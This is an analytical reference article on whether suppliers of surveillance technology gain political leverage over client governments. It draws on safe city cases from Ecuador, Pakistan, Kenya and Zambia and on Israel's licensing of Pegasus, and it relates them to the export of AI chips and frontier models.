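# Supplier leverage in surveillance technology exports and its lessons for exporting AI chips and frontier models

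## What does it mean for a supplier to have leverage over a government?

Governments buy much of their surveillance equipment abroad. Police forces buy camera networks and the software that connects them, communications ministries buy filters for the national internet, and intelligence services buy spyware for phones. For much of the twentieth century, foreign ministries also bought machines to encrypt their cables. The sellers come from a fairly small number of countries, including China, Israel, the United States and several European states, and many keep installing, updating and repairing the equipment for years. A client government (the state that buys or uses the system) may be unable to run its own police headquarters without a foreign firm that answers to a foreign state. Whether the foreign state can then tell the client what to do, as analysts often conclude, depends on what the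 client would lose if the service stopped and what the supplier would lose by stopping it.

### What governments buy, and what sellers keep

A safe city system is a police platform that joins cameras, sensors, databases and a command centre, usually in one package. The software combines criminal records, other government files, live video, and face and number-plate recognition. Huawei, the Chinese company that sells the most of these platforms, uses the name "safe city" for them. Greitens (2020), in *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports*, found Chinese platforms of this kind in at least 80 countries between 2008 and 2019, not counting cities that had only bought Chinese cameras. In its 2018 report, Huawei said it had more than 700 cities as customers, in over 100 countries and regions. Greitens suspects that the true number is between Huawei's marketing figures and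 the lower counts by Western think tanks.

Internet filtering equipment sits on the links that carry a country's traffic. It uses deep packet inspection to examine data as they pass, and blocks or slows whatever matches a list. The list might include the addresses of banned sites or the traffic patterns of virtual private networks, the encrypted tunnels people use to get around the filter. Sandvine, a company with Canadian roots, and China's Geedge Networks have both sold such equipment to governments or their telecoms operators. If nobody updates the list, the filter still blocks the old sites but lets through more and more of the traffic its owner wants to stop.

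Pegasus, the best-known phone spyware, is made by the Israeli company NSO Group. It can switch on a phone's microphone, and it can copy messages that apps encrypt in transit because it reads them on the phone itself. It gets in through software flaws that Apple or Google has not yet fixed, so the vendor has to look for a new flaw each time one is fixed. A government that buys spyware is therefore buying something close to a subscription. The vendor also needs an export licence, a government's permission to sell or service a controlled product abroad, which for Pegasus comes from Israel's defence ministry. Commentators who argue that a licence can win diplomatic favours often cite Saudi Arabia's use of Pegasus.

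Cipher machines are the oldest of these products. They scramble diplomatic and military messages, and the buyer must trust that the maker has kept no way to unscramble them. The Swiss firm Crypto AG sold them to more than a hundred governments, and for part of that time the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned the firm. A cipher machine works for years with little help from its maker, so the maker gains far more from being able to read the messages than from threatening to stop the machine.

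After delivery, a supplier may still control several layers of a system. It may be the only source of spare parts, issue the software updates, employ the repair engineers, hold or have access to the data, or have arranged the loan. Contracts divide these layers very differently, even when the vendor is the same. According to Greitens, the director of a Huawei safe city project in Malta said that Huawei would not operate the equipment or have direct access, even for technical support, and that the data would stay in the country. In the Philippines, officials also promised that Filipinos would handle all the data, but China's Export-Import Bank was to lend 19.11 billion of the project's 20.31 billion pesos, about 94 per cent. The layers may also belong to different firms, sometimes Chinese and Western ones in the same city. Greitens notes that no systematic public information exists on how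 many agreements contain data protections like Malta's.

### What leverage is, and what it is not

Leverage is a supplier's or exporting state's ability to get a client government to do what it otherwise would not. The idea comes from the political scientist Robert Dahl, who defined power in much these terms in 1957. *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025) adopts it and adds that the target must find the demanded action burdensome, and will take it only if complying leaves it better off than refusing. Economists call this second condition the participation constraint. It limits the power of even a large, rich state, because a demand will fail if complying would hurt the target more than the punishment for refusing.

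The definition excludes much of what people loosely call influence. Profit on a sale the buyer wanted is not leverage. A vendor that doubles the maintenance fee of a ministry with no other supplier has power over the price, but this is little evidence that the vendor's home state could change the ministry's foreign policy. Goodwill is not leverage either, since officials who trained in a country and liked it may take its side without being threatened. Shared interests are the hardest to distinguish from leverage. A government that censors its own press may buy Chinese filters and also vote with China on internet governance, but it might have voted the same way if it had bought Canadian filters. Establishing leverage therefore requires some reason to think the client would otherwise have acted differently.

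A supplier can use promises as well as threats. Clayton and colleagues treat a threat as something that worsens the target's position if it refuses, and a promise as something that improves its position if it agrees. Their example of a promise is the nuclear deal in which the United States offered India civilian nuclear technology in return for joining non-proliferation efforts. Offering an export licence for a system that the client does not yet have is also a promise. Once the client's police have reorganised around the system, the possibility that the licence will not be renewed becomes a threat. Clayton and colleagues expect producers who foresee a cut-off to shift production home in advance, and expect the prospect of a reward to have a more muted effect.

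### Hirschman and the power to interrupt trade

The modern theory begins with the economist Albert Hirschman's 1945 book *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade*, which examined how Nazi Germany had arranged its trade to gain power over its neighbours. Hirschman argued that both sides gain from trade, but either state can stop it at its border, and the stoppage may hurt one side much more than the other. The side with more to lose will then make concessions to keep the goods moving. How much a buyer has to lose depends on how hard it would be to find another seller.

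Adam Smith saw the danger of concentrated trade but thought free trade would remove it by spreading commerce across "a great number of small channels", none large enough to worry about. Hirschman did not think free trade would remove the imbalances between trading partners. A government that buys a national camera platform from a single vendor relies on one large channel.

Liu and Yang (2025), in *International Power*, tested Hirschman's idea on trade between 2001 and 2021. For each pair of countries, they measured how lopsided import dependence was in each sector, giving more weight to sectors where buyers find it hard to switch. They compared this with 19 million recorded events between governments, from offers to negotiate to military threats. A rise of one standard deviation in one country's power over another was associated with 38.4 per cent more engagement and negotiation the following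 year (18.8 per cent at the median). To check that diplomacy was not driving the trade, they repeated the analysis using only shifts predicted from importers' purchases before 2000 and exporters' sales to other countries, and the relationship held. It was stronger for complex goods and goods with few substitutes, and electrical machinery, the customs category that includes cameras and computer chips, was among the sectors where it was strongest.

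This is good evidence that governments take lopsided dependence seriously, but weaker evidence that dependence makes them give way. More talks need not mean more concessions, and Liu and Yang say they cannot assess what the talks achieved. Their other main finding suggests that countries can defend themselves by cutting imports from a partner when relations sour, which reduces the partner's leverage over them.

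### Chokepoints and panopticons

Hirschman's theory concerns pairs of countries, while *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) looks at networks. Banks, internet companies and manufacturers tend to rely on the same few central hubs, because a hub is cheaper and more useful when everyone else uses it. SWIFT, the Belgian-based cooperative through which banks send each other payment instructions, linked about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 and some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. Its founders wanted efficiency, but the network also gave the states with authority over SWIFT two new kinds of power.

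Farrell and Newman describe two kinds of leverage. The chokepoint effect is the power to deny others something they depend on. The panopticon effect is the power that comes from seeing the information that passes through a system one supplies or runs. To use either, a state needs legal or physical control of the network's hub and domestic laws that let it give the order. By their account, the United States and its allies, acting together, could both read SWIFT's traffic and shut banks out of the system. The United States could gather information over the internet on its own, but it had no domestic institutions that would let it demand that other countries be cut out of the network.

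Applying these terms to surveillance exports stretches them a little. Farrell and Newman expressly distinguish network power from the older case of a buyer who relies on one seller and has no substitute, and most camera and filter contracts look like the older case. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, likewise ties the concept to an actor's position in an embedded network. The two effects still describe well enough what a single seller might do, though a seller with several competitors lacks a hub's control. *Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (2026) objects that the framework explains why a state at the hub has leverage but attributes the target's reaction to its place in the network and leaves out its internal politics. That omission matters a great deal for surveillance because the people who lose most when a system is shut off may be a president and a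 security chief, who also decide whether to give in.

### A test for threats of cut-off

A cut-off is a supplier or its home state ending service, updates, licences or access. The following test of whether the threat of one could work is this reference's own device. It is a rough cousin of the economists' models, good for telling large effects from small ones and not much more. Let v be the client's loss for each month without the system, T the replacement time (the months it needs to get an adequate substitute) and K the cost of the replacement. After a cut-off the client loses roughly

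v × T + K

unless it would lose less by giving the system up altogether, in which case the smaller figure counts. A demand can succeed only if it costs the client less than this. The supplier must also be able to bear its own losses from carrying out the threat, including the alarm of its other buyers.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a capital city's safe city system is worth $4 million a month to the government and has eight years of life left. A replacement would take 24 months and cost $60 million. If the supplier cut the system off, the government would lose $156 million (4 × 24 + 60) by replacing it, or $384 million by going without one for eight years. Now suppose the supplier's home state threatens a cut-off unless the government cancels a telecoms contract with a rival country, which would cost it $100 million. The government does better to comply. If it could switch vendors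 in six months for the same $60 million, perhaps because its cameras work with other companies' software, a cut-off would cost it only $84 million, and it would do better to refuse.

| Case | Monthly loss (v) | Months to replace (T) | Cost to replace (K) | Loss from cut-off | A demand costing $100m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow replacement | $4m | 24 | $60m | $156m | can succeed |
| Fast replacement | $4m | 6 | $60m | $84m | fails |
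| Little-used system | $0.5m | 24 | $60m | $48m (does without) | fails |

With the other figures unchanged, the break-even point is ten months. In the last row, replacing the system would cost $72 million in all, so the government switches it off for good and loses $48 million instead.

Carrying out the threat would also cost the supplier money. Suppose the contract would earn it another $80 million, at $10 million a year, and the client would stop repaying the $50 million it still owes on a loan. If five other governments each responded by taking away business worth $30 million in profit, the supplier would lose $280 million in all. If the client guesses that nobody will spend that much to punish a refusal, it will refuse. The company and its home state may also not want the same thing, because the company would bear most of these losses while the state collected the concession.

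Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, give reasons to expect T to shrink when suppliers exploit it. In finance, for example, Russia began building its own payment system and links to Chinese ones after the sanctions that followed its 2014 annexation of Crimea, and the much heavier sanctions of 2022 had less effect than many expected. They also argue that a supplier's power falls quickly once an alternative exists. A supplier with 95 per cent of a market can dictate terms, but at 85 per cent buyers have an alternative. They therefore suggest that a dominant state can gain by credibly limiting its own demands, since each use of its power encourages other buyers to look elsewhere.

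The test doesn't account for changes in the monthly loss, which is rarely constant. Cameras keep recording for a long time without updates, while spyware may soon stop getting into new phones. A client that expects repeated demands should also compare the cost of replacement with the combined burden of meeting them. *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) traces a dominant country's power to its ability to coordinate threats across separate economic relationships. A government that fears losing its cameras, loans and export market all at once is under far more pressure than one that fears losing only its cameras. In that case, though, the surveillance contract may add very little to the pressure.

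Leverage is also hard to observe. Clayton and colleagues point out that the most powerful threats are never carried out, because the target complies. A record with few cut-offs is therefore consistent with either strong leverage or none. The best evidence would be a documented demand, tied to a threat, after which the target changed course to its own disadvantage. A concession that is merely well timed is much weaker evidence, and proof that a supplier could switch something off shows only that it could have made the threat.

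### The claim that exports buy obedience

This evidence bears on the strong claim that surveillance exports make client governments dependent on the supplier's state and therefore obedient to it. *The Tech Trojan Horse* (Flemming, 2020) makes the fullest case for this claim, about China. It argues that poor authoritarian governments cannot build these systems themselves, so they rely on Chinese firms to operate and maintain them. On this account, their rulers come to need the systems to stay in power, and in time "China could coerce an unruly client state" by threatening to take them away. The executive summary, by Flemming and Smith, adds maintenance, upgrades and access to data to the list of ties. In the trade press, SecurityInfoWatch's *Exporting Orwell* extends the argument to loans and claims that vendor lock-in affects sovereign decisions. The Atlantic Council's *China's Surveillance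 Ecosystem and the Global Spread of Its Tools* (2022) makes a milder case, that the exports help Beijing expand its influence while the buyers pursue their own local aims.

Flemming's "could" matters because the brief describes a threat that China might make and documents no case of China cutting off a surveillance client. The concessions the brief says China has already won, land from Tajikistan and ports in Sri Lanka and Djibouti, came from debt. In its examples from Uganda and Zambia, Huawei technicians allegedly helped governments spy on their opponents, which is a service to those governments.

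Market shares give only limited support to the claim that China has leverage over the governments that buy its surveillance technology. China Observers' *Surveillance Capitalism with Chinese Characteristics* reports that in 2023 China supplied 51 per cent of Africa's surveillance technology imports and 49 per cent of those of Southwest Asia and North Africa, against 22 and 18 per cent from the European Union. Those shares are large but far below the 95 per cent at which, on Clayton and colleagues' reasoning, a buyer has almost no way out. A government choosing its first system has alternatives, even if they cost more. Any strong leverage must come later, from the time and money it takes to replace what the police already use. *Surveillance Capitalism with Chinese Characteristics* argues that Huawei and ZTE have positioned themselves to win the later upgrade contracts.

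Other research casts doubt on parts of the claim. *Export of Digital Surveillance Technologies From China to Developing Countries*, a rapid literature review, found no reports of the Chinese state pressing developing countries to adopt surveillance technology. This suggests that Beijing does not force equipment on reluctant buyers, but it doesn't show whether Beijing pressures governments that have already bought it. The International Republican Institute's *The Global Expansion of PRC Surveillance Technology* found that China gives priority to the buying government's absolute control over the technology and its data. A supplier that wanted to use the technology to control its clients would be unlikely to make that a selling point, unless the promise were false.

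The same logic applies to suppliers outside China. If dependence makes governments obedient, then dependence on Israeli spyware or on American or European filters should do so too, and the test is the same for all of them.

### Chips, models and weights

The same question now arises for artificial intelligence. AI chips are processors that carry out many simple calculations in parallel, which is most of the work of training and running a modern AI model. Nvidia, an American company, designs the leading ones, and TSMC in Taiwan makes them. Data centres use thousands of these chips to supply compute, the processing power that AI depends on. A country that owns its chips can ordinarily keep using them after the seller stops selling, so a refusal to sell hurts it gradually, as its chips fall behind newer ones. If it rents compute from a foreign cloud company instead, it can lose access much faster.

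A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Training produces a set of model weights, the numbers that make up the model, and anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model without its developer. Some developers publish their weights. Others offer only hosted access, in which the model stays on servers run by the developer or a cloud company, and users send in requests and get answers back. Hosted access looks much more like what Farrell and Newman call a hub than a camera contract does, because many clients depend on the same few servers, whose operator can refuse service immediately and may be able to see the data that passes through. The June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models is directly relevant to the power to refuse service.

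Export controls are laws that require a licence to export certain goods. A licence may carry an end-use condition, which limits what the buyer may do with the product. A state's diffusion policy is its set of rules and programmes on which countries may get its AI chips and models, and on what terms. It determines who gets a licence. A state's power to withhold goods has the limits Hirschman described. Clayton and colleagues write that denying China the machines that the Dutch company ASML makes for printing advanced chips works only as long as China can neither buy nor build close substitutes. They used language models to read companies' earnings calls and analysts' reports, and found that Chinese firms responded to American chip controls by spending more on research at home.

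## What hold do loans, installation and repairs give the sellers of safe city systems?

Safe city contracts are useful for studying leverage that builds up after a sale. A Chinese state bank often lends the money, a Chinese contractor installs the system, and the police then rely on that contractor for parts, software and repairs. Several of these projects have failed publicly, and inquiries by auditors, judges and members of parliament show what each side did when the cameras stopped working or the money stopped coming.

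### How many deals there are

CSIS's *Watching Huawei’s “Safe Cities”*, a 2019 brief from a Washington think tank, lists 73 agreements in 52 countries. It covers only Huawei and counts generously. It includes memoranda of understanding as well as contracts, and an agreement qualifies if it involves just one item from Huawei's public-safety range, such as a command centre or number-plate recognition. A single agreement might cover a whole country or one private development. Greitens's figure of at least 80 countries covers every Chinese vendor under a stricter rule. Neither figure measures how many of the systems work.

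CSIS found that 71 per cent of the agreements were in countries rated partly free or not free by Freedom House, an American group that grades political freedom. The same share were in middle-income countries, and income predicted a purchase about as well as the freedom rating did. Many buyers were therefore governments with some money but not enough to pay for a national police platform outright.

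*Chinese Companies Expand Surveillance Projects in Africa* (Shinn, 2026) cites a March 2026 tally of at least 26 African countries with Chinese safe city systems. The tally includes operating, planned and stalled projects, so it is a better measure of the sales effort's reach than of dependence. Guinea is the latest addition, with a loan from China's Export-Import Bank for cameras at 324 sites in eight cities.

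Spending is harder to establish. Inter Press Service's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa to Spy* (2026) reports a study by the Institute of Development Studies, a British research centre, which found that 11 African countries had spent at least $2 billion on these systems. Nigeria spent over $470 million, Mauritius $456 million and Kenya $219 million. The study has no figures for two of the countries and only incomplete accounts for the rest. Korean, Israeli and American companies also sell such systems in Africa, but Chinese companies supplied and funded the vast majority.

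Soft loans typically pay for the Chinese packages, according to Semafor's *Africa's rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026). CSIS's *China's Smart Cities in Africa* adds that African governments like this money partly because it comes without the political conditions usually attached to Western aid. This is some evidence against the idea that the loans are meant to extract concessions, though a lender can still raise political conditions that were left out of the contract.

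### Ecuador's ECU-911, from loan to upgrade

ECU-911, Ecuador's national network of emergency call centres and street cameras, is the best-documented safe city system. Ecuador defaulted on its debts in 2008 and lost access to its usual lenders. Autonomía Digital's *The Impact of China's Digital Security Model in Ecuador* (2026) describes how Chinese banks then provided loans tied to Chinese state-owned suppliers. An entry in AidData's research database on Chinese lending, *CDB provides $240 million loan to set up security service ECU 911*, records that the China Development Bank committed the money in 2012 and expected repayment between December 2013 and December 2019. Ecuador backed the loan with oil export commitments.

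Oil secured the loan, so the bank would not have needed to threaten the cameras if Ecuador had stopped paying. The oil would have given the bank the same power over Ecuador if the loan had paid for a road.

In December 2011 Ecuador's security ministry awarded a contract worth more than $60 million directly to CAMC, a Chinese engineering company, without first analysing its unit prices, according to an audit by the comptroller general obtained by the investigative outlet La Fuente. CAMC was to build twelve regional centres, a national centre and an operations room. The two sides agreed to end the contract in 2013, when CAMC had delivered seven centres and collected the full price. The ministry then hired CEIEC, a Chinese state-owned electronics company, to finish the work for $38.1 million.

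CEIEC had promised a team of 19 professionals, but the auditors found only four of them registered as its employees in the social security records. Ecuadorian subcontractors did the building. One of them charged $795,136 for cabling three centres, and CEIEC billed the state $2.78 million for the same work. In all, the auditors identified about $33 million in unjustified payments, of which $23.7 million went to CEIEC, more than 60 per cent of the original price of its contract.

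Both companies cited confidentiality clauses and withheld documents about their subcontractors, so the auditors could not work out how many there were or what the work had really cost. The auditors also blamed Ecuadorian officials for approving the bills without checking them, and concluded that the facts amounted to embezzlement under Ecuador's criminal code. These findings are strong evidence that the companies overcharged Ecuador and that it could not check what it was paying for. But nobody has shown that the companies used their position to make Ecuador do anything except pay, so the findings are not evidence of leverage in the sense used here.

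Training took place during the construction. The International Republican Institute's case study of Ecuador treats Chinese police training as a separate channel from the companies' sales. Other safe city contracts sometimes include technical consulting by the vendor.

China provided the upgrade as aid. According to AidData, the Chinese embassy's commercial office signed an agreement in November 2015 to supply more ECU-911 equipment for coastal and rural areas, after a feasibility study that August. AidData's *Chinese Government provides $10 million grant for ECU 911 Project* puts China's contribution in 2016 at $10 million, with CEIEC again doing the work. Free equipment from the original contractor helps the client but also makes it more expensive to change suppliers later. There is no mention in these records of a threat to withhold repairs or a political demand tied to the system.

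The clearest pressure in Ecuador came before anyone installed a camera. The government needed credit, accepted Chinese contractors along with it, and gave up the chance to compare bids. If Ecuador would otherwise have held an open tender, that was a concession, but a commercial one.

### Lahore, where Huawei stopped the repairs

The effects of a vendor withdrawing maintenance are clearest in Lahore, the capital of Pakistan's Punjab province. Huawei won an $84.7 million contract there in 2016, according to LUMS's *The Role of Safe Cities in Increasing Public Safety* (2023). The Punjab Safe Cities Authority, which the provincial police run, ended up with about 8,000 cameras, a command centre and a system that issues traffic fines automatically.

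On 1 December 2019 Huawei stopped its maintenance work because the authority had not paid it. Dawn's *Half of Lahore no more on Safe City radar* (2020) attributed the delay to the finance department, which had not released 266 million rupees that a government committee had approved for Huawei. By mid-January about half the cameras were offline, and the traffic fines had almost stopped. An official blamed a struggle between the police and the civil service for control of the authority. The finance secretary replied that his department had already released a large sum and had obtained approval for more.

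Some later failures had causes other than Huawei's withdrawal. In Dawn's *Modern policing project in Punjab losing steam* (2021), insiders estimated that an average of 40 per cent of cameras were broken and blamed poor management, while the authority's director blamed power cuts. Nearly 100 trained officers had left. Cameras have failed on a similar scale in Quetta, another Pakistani provincial capital, where a provincial assembly committee found 600 to 800 out of order and blamed negligence, according to Dawn's *Major anomalies found in Quetta Safe City Project*.

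The pattern of failures in Lahore still points to the vendor. Dawn reported that in September 2022 a third of the cameras (2,500 of 7,678) were down, compared with 64 of the 66 electronic road signs and nearly all of the 1,000 facial recognition cameras. The parts that depended most on specialised software had failed almost completely. In an interview for *Two years on, safe city cameras still inoperative* (Ilyas, 2022), the authority's chief operating officer, Kamran Khan, now accused Huawei of breaking a five-year maintenance agreement. Huawei's local partner was meanwhile suing it over several matters, including alleged hidden access to data.

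The authority looked for substitutes by identifying 137,000 places with privately owned cameras that it might use, connecting 51 cameras on the ring road, and negotiating for access to 600 more along the metro bus line. Such measures reduce what a client loses each month after a cut-off, but they could not easily replace the facial recognition.

The dispute ended on 1 December 2022, three years to the day after Huawei stopped work. According to Punjab Safe Cities Authority's *PSCA and Chinese Company Huawei Signed Settlement Agreement* (2022), Huawei dropped all its demands, agreed to supply the necessary hardware and software at its own expense, and accepted payment for maintenance at the old rate of 104 rupees to the dollar. The rupee had lost about half its value since the original contract, so the old rate alone saved the authority a good deal of money. Khan admitted that the authority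 could not have managed without Huawei because so much of the system was proprietary.

The terms come from a client with an interest in claiming success. Dawn (2022) reported the same terms but attributed them to the authority, and Huawei's executive promised only "all possible support". The repairs also took longer than the three to four months that Khan expected. *Chinese firm to repair PSCA cameras* (The Express Tribune, 2023) reported that in June 2023 the equipment was still on a ship and the police chief hoped to have 6,500 cameras working by 14 August.

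Even allowing for that, Lahore counts against the view that control of repairs gives a supplier great power. Huawei carried out the cut-off, which damaged the system badly, over an unpaid 266 million rupees, roughly 2 per cent of the project's reported cost. The province still left the dispute unresolved for three years and then settled without paying anything extra. The loss from a cut-off has to be large for the people who decide, and in Punjab the police lost the cameras while the finance department held the money. A demand for a change in foreign policy would have gone to different officials, who might have cared more, but the episode gives no reason to think that broken cameras alone would have persuaded them.

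### Islamabad, where Huawei went to court

In Islamabad the unpaid bill was larger, and Huawei chose a different remedy. Huawei signed a $124.7 million contract with the interior ministry in December 2009, according to *ECC flays ministry over court appeal* (Bhutta, 2025). A concessional loan from China's Export-Import Bank covered $118.5 million. The loan expired before the final inspection and handover, which left 5 per cent, or $6.17 million, unpaid. The bank refused Pakistan's request to extend the loan.

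Huawei then sued the ministry in the Islamabad High Court, which ruled in October 2023 that the ministry had delayed the payment without justification. The ministry appealed, against the advice of the government's lawyers, and lost. In January 2025, years after the contract had expired, a cabinet committee approved the money and asked the ministry to explain why it had appealed.

Islamabad's cameras had been failing for years. In 2018 a minister told the Senate that more than 600 of the 1,800 were not working. A senior police officer had recently been abducted in the city and murdered, and investigators found nothing useful in the footage. The head of the national anti-corruption bureau ordered an inquiry, ProPakistani reported in *NAB Orders Investigation into Why 600 Out of 1800 Safe City Cameras* (2018). A year later, a parliamentary subcommittee said more than half were out of order,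 according to Dawn (2019). Officials blamed late repairs. There is no public evidence that Huawei withheld repairs to get its last 5 per cent, so Islamabad is a weaker case of a cut-off than Lahore.

### Kenya and Zambia

In Kenya, a local company acted as the intermediary between Huawei and the police. The interior ministry awarded the police system directly to Safaricom, the country's main mobile operator. According to a Parliament of Kenya report, the ministry told a parliamentary committee that earlier tenders had dragged on while crime got worse. Nation reported that Safaricom would build the radio network, command centre, cameras and police internet links, then hand them to the National Police Service. *The Rise of Chinese Surveillance Technology in Africa* (Jili, 2022) reports that Huawei supplied 1,800 cameras and the command centre in Nairobi.

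Kenya's Auditor General later found that 42 street cameras in Nairobi, part of a 437-million-shilling purchase, were not working because of poor maintenance, according to The Standard's *Why Sh437 million CCTV cameras in Nairobi are not working*. No evidence has emerged that a supplier caused the failure by withholding service, or that Huawei or Safaricom threatened to withhold it.

Zambia borrowed from both a Chinese and an American bank to pay for street cameras in Lusaka. In January 2013 its home affairs ministry signed a $210 million contract for the cameras with ZTE, another Chinese telecoms company. According to AidData's *China Development Bank provides $178.5 million loan for Safe City Project*, the minister, Edgar Lungu, cancelled the contract that September after an outcry over alleged kickbacks and the lack of competitive bidding, but the project returned after he became president.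 The China Development Bank lent $178.5 million for it in October 2016, and the government borrowed another $78.6 million from the British branch of Citibank in 2017. Together the two loans came to $47 million more than the ZTE contract.

Zambia defaulted on its foreign debt in 2020, and a new government under Hakainde Hichilema took office the following year. It told Chinese lenders that it would cancel loans they had agreed but not yet paid out. ITWeb Africa's *Zambia stops all digital projects as it looks to avert debt crisis* lists among these a $333.2 million loan for the second phase of Smart Zambia, a Huawei broadband and e-government project. The government made an exception for ZTE's cameras because they were 98 per cent complete (ITWeb Africa, 2022).

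*Zambian Bureaucratic Practices in Chinese-Financed Digital Projects* (Li, 2026) uses interviews with officials to explain these decisions. Zambia depended heavily on Chinese technology, engineers and finance. Under Lungu, finance officials thought Huawei's prices for Smart Zambia were inflated but felt they could do little about a project the president wanted. Under Hichilema, officials had more say, and they judged plans to extend camera surveillance in Lusaka politically risky and financially questionable. They also knew that cancellations might damage relations with Chinese lenders just as Zambia needed those lenders to restructure its debt.

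Zambia's debt restructuring suggests that lending did not give China great leverage over the country's digital projects. Zambia cancelled 14 Chinese loans without the lenders' agreement, according to AidData's *Zambia 2000-2023 China Development Finance Profile*. Its official creditors still agreed in June 2023 to restructure $6.3 billion of debt, including $4.1 billion owed to China's Export-Import Bank. Zambia would repay no principal until June 2026 and pay 1 per cent interest for the first 14 years.

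This is decent evidence that loans don't give the lender a strong hold, but China co-chaired the creditors' committee with France during the negotiations, which made it harder to attach a private demand. A bank that already doubted Zambia could repay may also have been happy to lend it less.

### The allegations about Huawei's staff

The most serious evidence from Uganda concerns Huawei's employees rather than loans or repairs. In August 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei employees had helped security officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents. It said technicians helped Ugandan police get into the encrypted messages of Robert Kyagulanyi, the singer and opposition politician known as Bobi Wine. In Zambia, employees allegedly helped officials get into the phones and Facebook pages of bloggers critical of President Edgar Lungu. Huawei and both governments denied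 the allegations. The newspaper reported no evidence that Beijing had ordered the work or that Huawei's executives in China knew of it.

Unwanted Witness, a Ugandan civil society group, has since made a similar claim, which may rest on the same reporting. According to Kisakye's summary in the Ugandan newspaper The Observer, the group says Huawei-assisted hacking in 2018 gave access to Kyagulanyi's WhatsApp and Skype accounts and led to mass arrests before and after the 2021 elections.

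If the allegations are true, the help was a service to the client rather than pressure on it, but it could still give the supplier a hold later. Police who cannot do the hacking themselves depend on the supplier's engineers, who also know something that a president would not want published. No evidence has emerged that Huawei or the Chinese state used either advantage. Publishing the information would also hurt Huawei, which has denied the allegations.

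Across African communications more broadly, Gagliardone (2020) found that more Chinese financing had not led to more authoritarian government, although safe city projects could expose people to intrusive surveillance where regulation was weak. The statistical studies of Huawei's transfers, discussed later, test that finding on a larger scale.

### What the sellers stand to lose

No public record from Ecuador, Pakistan, Kenya, Zambia or Uganda shows a supplier or lender using debt or repairs to win a political concession. The closest case is the Lahore settlement. A Chinese consul general attended it and Khan thanked the Chinese government for it, so Chinese diplomats had some part in ending the dispute, or at least wanted to appear to. But the concessions in the announced terms came from Huawei, and no one has reported a favour in return. A quiet political bargain would leave little trace,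 so one can't be ruled out, but for now claims of such bargains in these five countries are speculation.

The sellers and their lenders also risked not being paid. In 2023, the Export-Import Bank of China alone held nearly two-thirds of the official debt that Zambia was renegotiating. A camera vendor has less at stake, but Huawei spent years recovering the last 5 per cent of its payment in Islamabad, and in Lahore it worked for a client whose finance department would not release the money.

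A supplier that punished a client by letting its safe city system fail would alert every other buyer to the same risk. A public failure would also be bad advertising for Huawei, which sells safe cities on promised results. It claimed that crime in the areas of Kenya its systems covered fell by 46 per cent in 2015, though CSIS pointed out that Kenyan police figures showed a smaller fall in Nairobi and a slight rise in Mombasa. China's government has also put its own prestige into these systems. Xi Jinping visited the ECU-911 centre in Quito with Ecuador's president in November 2016, according to Diálogo Américas' *The Weight of China in Ecuador*.

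Suppliers also want the next contract. When Huawei was about to start repairs in Lahore, Punjab was preparing safe city projects worth 7 billion rupees in three more cities. That may well explain why Huawei gave way, although the company has not said so. A client government can also expel a supplier's staff. In 2019 Zambia deported the Chinese chief executive of TopStar, a television joint venture, and ended the visas of ten other Chinese employees. Officials told Li they had found the executive too assertive. In 2023 the Chinese partner, StarTimes, agreed to consider writing off part of Zambia's debt to it and promised to finish the network. TopStar sold television rather than surveillance, but it had the kind of operating role that supposedly gives a supplier power over its client.

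Rival sellers limit the hold further. In Zambia, anti-corruption campaigners said other bidders had offered lower prices than ZTE, and in the Philippines the American company IBM had its own city projects while Huawei was building there. Islamabad now buys its safe city equipment through the Frontier Works Organization, a Pakistani military engineering body, but the system still depends on foreign software. ProPakistani's *Senate Raises Concerns Over Foreign Software Used in Islamabad Safe City System* (2026) describes senators still questioning officials about that software some sixteen years after the original contract.

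## Has an exporter used a licence or maintenance to win a concession?

Saudi Arabia's use of the Pegasus spyware comes closer than any of the safe city cases to a case of an exporter winning a political concession. In 2020 Pegasus began to crash because Israel had let NSO Group's licence to serve the kingdom lapse. The Saudi crown prince telephoned Israel's prime minister, the spyware started working again, and Israeli airliners began to cross Saudi airspace. There is fairly good evidence that the lapsed licence caused the crashes and that the call ended them, but weaker evidence that Saudi Arabia opened its airspace in return.

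### How Israel licenses Pegasus

Israel classes NSO's Pegasus spyware as a weapon, so its defence ministry must approve every foreign sale. The government says it follows the guidelines of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among exporting countries on arms and sensitive technology, and weighs "diverse considerations", including human rights. *How Israel's Pegasus Spyware Stoked the Surveillance Debate* (Robinson) reports that some unnamed Israeli officials said foreign policy counted for more. A lawsuit supported by Amnesty International asked an Israeli court to revoke NSO's export licence, but failed (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2021).

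The licence covers service as well as the original sale. NSO may not maintain a client's system after the licence expires, so the ministry can refuse each time the licence comes up for renewal. A state that licensed only the sale would lose this power once the system was exported.

### The Saudi case

Nearly everything known about the case comes from *The Battle for the World's Most Powerful Cyberweapon* (Bergman and Mazzetti, 2022), a New York Times investigation. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who effectively rules Saudi Arabia, oversaw the purchase of Pegasus in 2017 for an installation fee of $55 million. In 2018 Saudi agents in Istanbul murdered Jamal Khashoggi, a dissident Saudi journalist who wrote for the Washington Post. A Saudi dissident said that the government had used Pegasus to spy on Khashoggi's communications. NSO denied any part in the killing, but its ethics committee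 urged it to shut down the Saudi systems, according to The Jerusalem Post. The company did so, then agreed in 2019 to switch them back on.

The Israeli state caused the next interruption in 2020, when the licence expired and the defence ministry declined to renew it, citing Saudi abuse of the spyware. The Times of Israel's *Saudi crown prince called Netanyahu to renew kingdom’s NSO spyware license* relays Bergman and Mazzetti's account of the following days. NSO could no longer carry out routine maintenance, and the Saudi systems were crashing. The crown prince's aides, NSO's executives, the defence ministry and the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, held numerous calls without solving the problem. The crown prince then telephoned Benjamin Netanyahu, the prime minister, and asked him to renew the licence.

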